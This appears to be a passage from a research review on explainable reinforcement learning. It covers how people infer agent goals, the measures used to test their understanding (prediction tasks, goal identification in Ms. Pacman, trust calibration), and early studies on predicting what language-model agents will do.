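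Charpentier and colleagues' results suggest instead that people infer goals when the evidence makes those goals clear, and otherwise imitate. If familiarity is what matters, an HIV specialist might infer goals from the same summary that led online participants to imitate. If it is clarity, the designer could encourage anyone to infer goals by marking the healthy range on each bar and showing what each drug does.

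Even users who know the agent's goal may struggle to predict its actions. In *PPS* (2024), Qian, Huang and Unhelkar told 33 people what a robot was trying to do and asked them to predict its next action in different situations. On average, participants got 6 out of 12 predictions right when the robot had to reach the closest door while avoiding one particular door, and 9 out of 12 when it had to complete several rescue tasks in a given order. Some participants may not have been paying attention, but others may have had trouble working out the individual steps towards a general aim. The IRL model assumes that users who know the agent's rewards will plan as well as the agent does, so it would overestimate how well these people could predict the robot's actions.

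### Matching what users believe

Qian and colleagues also tried to match examples to each user's beliefs. Their program starts with a list of policies that a user might think the robot follows. For the rescue robot, these are the 24 orders in which it could do its four tasks. The program asks the user to predict the robot's actions in situations that distinguish these policies, and estimates how strongly the user believes in each one. It then picks the examples that should most increase the user's belief in the correct policy.

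Unlike most user models, this one allows for people misunderstanding an example. Suppose a user gives the correct policy a 20% chance of being right, and would raise this to 60% after understanding a clip. If the program estimates a 50% chance that the user will understand the clip, it predicts that their belief will rise to 40%. The program uses the share of questions the user answers correctly to update its estimate of how often they understand examples.

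Qian and colleagues taught 30 students how a robot behaved, then told them that a software update might have changed its behaviour. Two groups each saw six new examples and took quizzes without learning the correct answers, but the program used only one group's answers to choose examples. That group later identified the robot's objectives and their order more accurately, scoring 86% against 71% for the navigation robot and 88% against 77% for the rescue robot. It also scored higher on questions about single actions, but the researchers reported a significant improvement only on the questions about objectives.

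Since both groups took quizzes, practice with questions can't explain the difference, although it might in Lee and colleagues' study of closed-loop teaching. But the program isn't very good at estimating beliefs. Among the 33 people who had been told the robot's aim, it identified exactly that policy for 12 in the rescue task and two in the navigation task, though it often found a very similar one. Rough estimates may be good enough to choose useful examples. Alternatively, the examples shown to the other group may have been poor. The personalised examples varied more from user to user, so a few bad choices would have affected fewer people.

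### Choosing examples when the user's reasoning is unknown

Designers still often assume that people reason by IRL, for example in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization*. The human studies don't justify relying on this assumption alone. Many people infer goals, but participants in the HIV task mostly imitated, and Huang and colleagues' participants made mistakes that a careful IRL reasoner would have avoided.

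There is a stronger case for using user models to avoid bad summaries. Real people learned little from the single example selected for the exact observer. A designer might have noticed this problem before showing the summary to anyone by testing it on both a simulated imitator and a more forgiving IRL reasoner, even without knowing which model was right.

Designers can also combine examples for different kinds of users. For the delivery robot, they could add a demonstration on the map with the long wall. This demonstration corrects the imitator's mistake and takes the IRL reasoner only a little time. If there isn't room for it, designers have to decide whose mistakes matter more, and may need to test some users first.

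### What would settle the question

Researchers could measure how people reason by adapting Levy and colleagues' method. Participants would watch an agent and then predict its actions in situations where imitators and IRL reasoners would disagree, such as the delivery robot's map with the long wall. They would then see one of three summaries of a second agent: one selected for their own way of reasoning, one selected for the other way, or one selected without simulating users but covering all the agent's strategies.

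All the summaries should use the same layout. Each condition should include many different summaries so that one bad set of examples can't determine the result. Researchers should pick the test questions at random from situations the summaries leave out. Questions on which the user models disagree could help show how people reason, but using them would overstate how much a matching summary helps in ordinary use.

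If people do better with matching summaries than with mismatched ones, but no better than with summaries that cover all strategies, then the user models describe how people reason, but designers don't need them. If matching makes no difference, people may be reasoning differently about the second agent than about the first. The researchers could check this by including situations for the second agent in which imitators and IRL reasoners would make different predictions.

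Researchers could test the effect of familiarity by giving the HIV task, with the real biomarker names, to specialists and to people with no medical training. Half of each group would also see which biomarker levels are healthy and how each drug changes them. If this extra information leads both groups to infer goals, clarity probably matters more than familiarity.

Studies of methods that adapt to individual beliefs need a different control group. Researchers could pair participants, ask both people the same kinds of questions, and show both the examples chosen based on one person's answers. The examples would then be equally varied for both, so any difference in what they learned would come from matching the examples to the person.

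## Which measures show that a user understands an agent?

A user may do well on a test of an agent's next action but badly on a question about its goal, or the other way round. For example, someone who watches a Pacman agent hunt blue ghosts may wrongly conclude that it eats power pills to protect itself. At a junction with a power pill on the left and normal pills on the right, this viewer will still correctly predict a left turn, but will be wrong about the agent's goal and about what it does after eating the power pill. Another viewer may realise that the agent hunts ghosts but fail to work out which way it will turn.

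The four views on explanation partly disagree because their supporters rely on different tests. Madumal and colleagues' causal explanations helped people predict single actions, while HIGHLIGHTS summaries helped people choose the better of two agents. Lage and colleagues tested predictions in states that a summary had left out, and Lee and colleagues scored whole routes. These results are compatible, because a method can do well on one test and badly on another.

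### Predicting the next action or a whole route

Tests that ask users to predict an agent's next action are easy to mark, because researchers only have to run the agent and see what it does. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that users may simply guess the answer, and that single actions may reveal little about an agent that takes thousands of them to reach its goal. These tests also rule out some useful explanations, because an explanation that mentions the next action gives away the answer.

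Questions about a state that researchers have just explained test local understanding, which is whether the user can follow that explanation. Questions about unfamiliar states, picked at random, come closer to testing global understanding, but the average score can still be misleading. If Pacman continues straight ahead in 90% of states, a user who always predicts this will be right 90% of the time without knowing anything about how the agent deals with ghosts. Researchers can check for this by reporting results for important states separately.

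A whole route is harder to guess, and predicting it requires the user to work out how the agent's actions fit together. Researchers can count how many predicted routes are optimal or measure their regret, which reflects how bad each route would be for the agent. On the delivery robot's third map, wrongly predicting a detour gives a regret of 3. On the second map, where the detour is shorter, the same mistake gives a regret of only 1. Counting optimal routes treats these two mistakes as equal. Users can still have low regret despite seriously misunderstanding the agent if their misunderstanding doesn't lead them to predict much worse routes on any of the test maps.

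Both scores assume that the robot takes optimal routes. Suppose it mistakenly drives through the mud on the first map, for a penalty of 5, when the penalty for going round would be 4. A user who correctly predicts this mistake has a regret of 1, while someone who knows the robot's rewards but has never watched it can wrongly predict the detour and have a regret of 0. If an agent makes mistakes, researchers should compare people's predictions with the routes it actually takes.

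### Questions about overall behaviour

Choosing the better of two agents is a realistic task for someone deciding which one to use. It requires a judgement about overall behaviour, but people can choose correctly for poor reasons, such as the single captures that swayed many of Amir and Amir's participants. They may also know which agent is better without knowing when it will fail.

Participants in Septon and colleagues' study ranked an agent's priorities, which tests whether people know the agent's goals. But a correct ranking may not be enough to predict the agent's actions. For example, a user may know that the delivery robot would rather take one extra action than cross mud, without knowing whether it would take four extra actions to avoid the mud.

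When people describe an agent's strategy in their own words, they can mention things the researchers would not have thought to ask about, such as the exaggerated penalties that eight of Anderson and colleagues' participants noticed. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* reports a "mental model score" based on such descriptions. The score depends on the marking scheme and on how well people express themselves, so a participant with a good intuitive grasp of the agent could still have scored badly.

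Gyevnar and Towers also suggest asking users about the agent's sub-goals, which lie between its next action and its final goal. In their example, a small game in which a soldier protects villagers from skeletons, the soldier's next sub-goal might be to cross the nearest bridge. But researchers have no agreed way to establish an agent's true sub-goal, so they may have to label the situations by hand.

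In another of their tests, people say what would have to change for the agent to act differently. One answer might be that the soldier would have time to attack the nearest skeleton if the villager stood three tiles closer. This tests whether people understand the causes of a decision. Asking whether Pacman would still turn left if the ghost beyond the power pill were gone, for example, could expose the viewer who thinks it eats power pills for protection. But this would be a poor test of explanations that show altered situations, because those explanations may already contain the answer.

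### Naming the goal in Ms. Pacman

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people recruited online to identify the goals of agents playing Ms. Pacman. They trained four agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating power pills and blue ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as soon as possible. Each question showed a game situation with an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and participants picked that agent's goal from the four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

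The study compared four kinds of explanation. One was a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training. Another was a text and chart of the rewards it expected over the next 40 time steps. The other two concerned only the next action: a sentence naming it, and a SARFA saliency map of the objects that influenced it. Everyone answered four questions for each kind, which gave 400 answers per kind. These are the results, where "confident" includes "very confident":

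| Explanation | Correct answers | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Average rating of own understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar past situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of future rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Only the videos led to accuracy clearly better than chance for all four goals. Even with videos, accuracy ranged from 69.3% for the agent that pursued power pills and ghosts to 40.5% for the one that ate dots. People mistook the dot-eating agent for the ghost-hunting one more often than they identified it correctly, perhaps because an agent that hunts ghosts also eats many dots on the way.

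With the reward forecasts, people recognised the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5% of the time but did little better than chance on the others. This agent was the only one with negative rewards, so participants could identify it from the minus signs without understanding how it played. With the descriptions of the next action, they recognised the surviving agent 46.5% of the time, partly because they chose "survive" so often. They gave that answer 144 times out of 400, although it was correct only 100 times.

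With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. For example, participants answered that the agent that tried to lose a life wanted to eat dots in 37 of 100 cases. Towers and colleagues suggest that the objects people consider important for a given goal differ from those that matter to the network. Overall accuracy was 22.5%, which is too close to the 25% expected from guessing to establish that the maps made people do worse than chance.

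This is good evidence that people learn more about an agent's goal from seeing what it does over time than from information about its next action. Saliency maps can still be useful for other purposes, since SARFA had helped chess players solve puzzles. The survey itself may also partly explain the low scores. Several participants said the task or the explanations confused them, and the survey had no attention checks after the initial comprehension questions. Towers and colleagues also noticed that their agents sometimes acted against their own goals, which would have made those goals harder to recognise.

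### Feeling that you understand

Participants were often confident when they were wrong. With the descriptions of the next action, they were confident in more than half of their answers, but only 28% of those were right. Of the 48 answers in which they were very confident, only 20.8% were right. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy with the videos, where 31% of the unconfident answers and 60% of the very confident ones were right.

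People's ratings of how well they understood each explanation did not correlate with their accuracy either. They gave the reward forecasts the lowest rating, although these led to the second-best results. They rated the descriptions of the next action almost as highly as the videos, although accuracy was 24 percentage points lower with the descriptions. People may have mistaken understanding a simple sentence, such as "the agent will move left", for understanding the agent.

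Septon and colleagues also found that better performance did not make people more satisfied. In both their driving and Pacman studies, the groups that saw reward bars gave better answers than those that did not. But satisfaction ratings did not differ between the groups in the driving study. In Pacman, people who saw only clips of likely states gave an average rating of 4.93 out of 7, while the other three groups, who saw important states, reward bars or both, all averaged between 5.34 and 5.39.

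Ratings can still be useful, since people may not use an explanation they dislike. Gyevnar and Towers recommend collecting them alongside performance tests, partly to find out whether people's confidence is justified. They warn that someone with a strong but incorrect belief about an agent may be worse off than someone who received no explanation.

### Trust that matches what the agent can do

A higher trust rating is an improvement only if the agent is reliable enough to justify it. Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches the agent's reliability. If an explanation raises users' trust in both a good and a bad agent, it has probably persuaded them without helping them tell the two apart.

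Users' decisions about when to take over from an agent can show calibration better than a rating. Suppose a self-driving car would fail in 10 of 100 situations. A passenger who always takes over prevents every failure but intervenes unnecessarily 90 times, and one who never takes over prevents none. A passenger who prevents 8 of the failures with only 4 unnecessary interventions has a much better idea of when the car needs help. Researchers therefore have to count both prevented failures and unnecessary interventions.

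Users' decisions can reveal differences that trust ratings miss, as they did in Huang and colleagues' study of critical states. But the participants only said what they would do, and might act differently in a real car.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as an open question whether users judge the reliability of AI agents accurately. It recommends following users as they gain experience to see whether their trust approaches the right level. It also proposes comparing the effects of measured reliability figures and of an agent's own statements of confidence, which may mislead people.

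### What counts as an objective measure

Gyevnar and Towers call a measure objective if it records what people do with an explanation instead of what they say about it. Besides prediction tests, they suggest measuring how well a person and an agent complete a task together, or how often they get in each other's way. These measures are close to practical use, but a team may do well without any explanation, so Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that receives no explanation or only a description of the next action. Compared with a description of the next action, the SARFA maps in the Ms. Pacman study did worse, and the reward forecasts did only six percentage points better.

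*XRL-Bench* (2024) uses "objective" differently, to describe measures that don't involve people. These include fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the agent, and stability, which is whether similar inputs lead to similar explanations. The argument for them is that people tend to favour simple explanations, so relying on human judgement may reward persuasive ones. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the word in the same sense and notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure explainability.

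Persuasive but false explanations are a much bigger problem for satisfaction ratings than for prediction tests, because they usually lead users to wrong predictions. They may occasionally lead to right ones, as when a viewer correctly predicts Pacman's left turn for the wrong reason. Fidelity measures can catch such explanations, but they can't show that people understand an accurate one. Tests with people remain uncommon. Saulières found that 55 of 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning included a user study of their methods.

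### From crowdworkers and small games to experts and real systems

Many participants in these studies were crowdworkers, who may have little reason to care about the agent beyond a small bonus. Experts could do better or worse. A clinician would know which biomarker levels are healthy, which Lage and colleagues' participants could only guess. But a clinician might also expect the agent to treat patients as a doctor would, and miss the cases where it doesn't. A study with clinicians would need a group without explanations to measure how much clinicians could predict from medical knowledge alone.

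Towers and colleagues checked whether people's age, gender, education and knowledge of AI or the game predicted their accuracy. Together these characteristics accounted for about 22% of the variation in accuracy, and they concluded that none was a useful predictor. This suggests that some familiarity with AI makes little difference among crowdworkers, but the study did not recruit specialists who work with such agents.

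In small games, researchers can show the whole state, offer a short list of possible actions and choose the agent's rewards, all of which is harder with deployed systems. To test whether people can name an agent's goal, Towers and colleagues trained a separate agent for each possible answer, which would rarely be practical for a commercial driving system. Gyevnar and Towers consider gridworlds and simple games a necessary first step, and suggest a public competition to encourage work on more realistic tasks.

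The accuracy figures are unlikely to hold in other settings. The 53% result depends on the four goals, and would probably have been higher without the two that people confused. The gap between confidence and accuracy is more likely to appear elsewhere, because researchers have found it with different explanations, tasks and systems.

### Predicting what language-model agents will do

Language model agents now write code, edit files and send emails for people, but very few studies from 2026 seem to test whether users can predict what these agents will do.

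The closest measure comes from a small experiment in *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) with 16 people who use coding agents. Each participant supplied a recording of their own work with an agent. A program built a simulated version of the participant from this recording and used it to repeat part of the session with three different agents. Participants predicted how they would rank the agents, read the new sessions without knowing which agent was which, and then ranked the agents.

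Fourteen of the 16 participants changed their ranking of the three agents, and ten changed their first choice. Three agents can be ranked in six ways, so with random guesses about 13 people would change their ranking and 11 their first choice. The participants therefore predicted their own verdicts about as well as chance. The most common lesson, which 12 people mentioned, was that a smaller and cheaper model was good enough for their task.

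The experiment shows that examples from people's own work can change their minds, but it does not show that their new rankings were more accurate. Each session lasted at most three turns, and a longer one might have revealed the larger models' strengths. Kim and colleagues did not ask participants to predict particular actions, such as whether an agent would commit a code change too early.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested predictions more directly, but with a model that only answered questions. They showed 28 people a yes/no question and the answer from GPT-4, a language model from 2023, and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. After participants also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14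 more correct predictions out of 700.

The explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the related question. In other cases, people gave up a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that did not determine the model's answer. Hong and Roth also had a language model make the same predictions, and it agreed with people only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Researchers should therefore be careful about using language models in place of human participants.

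Other recent work studies related kinds of understanding. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) uses interviews to study what people assume about an AI's reasoning, agency, knowledge and capacity when they give it long tasks. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) asks people which kinds of failure they have experienced. According to *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who used a coding agent understood the resulting code less well than people who wrote it with help from a chatbot, although they preferred the agent. Someone could fail a test of whether they understood the code while knowing very well how the agent behaves.

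Earlier studies suggest that people generalise too freely from what they see an AI do. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an agent's abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected about 19,000 examples of how people generalise from a language model's right and wrong answers. More capable models sometimes did worse on the tasks people chose to give them, especially when mistakes had serious consequences, because people expected these models to succeed on tasks they then failed.

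Researchers can't reuse the Pacman tests unchanged for language-model agents. An agent that writes text or commands has almost unlimited next actions to choose from, and may act differently when given the same request twice. Questions about behaviour with consequences would be more manageable. In their call for papers for a 2027 workshop, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* give the example of a user who thinks a coding agent can't read files on the project's ignore list. If this is wrong, the user may unintentionally send sensitive data to another company. Researchers could ask people how likely the agent is to open such a file, then run the agent many times and compare their answers with how often it does.

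Programs can already make some predictions of this kind. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used a statistical model to infer a language model's beliefs from some of its responses and predict others. For highly capable language models, the statistical model accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in those other responses. These language models also behaved more consistently across settings, so predicting their behaviour required less information about each setting. To find out whether people can make similar use of this consistency, researchers would have to test people's predictions.
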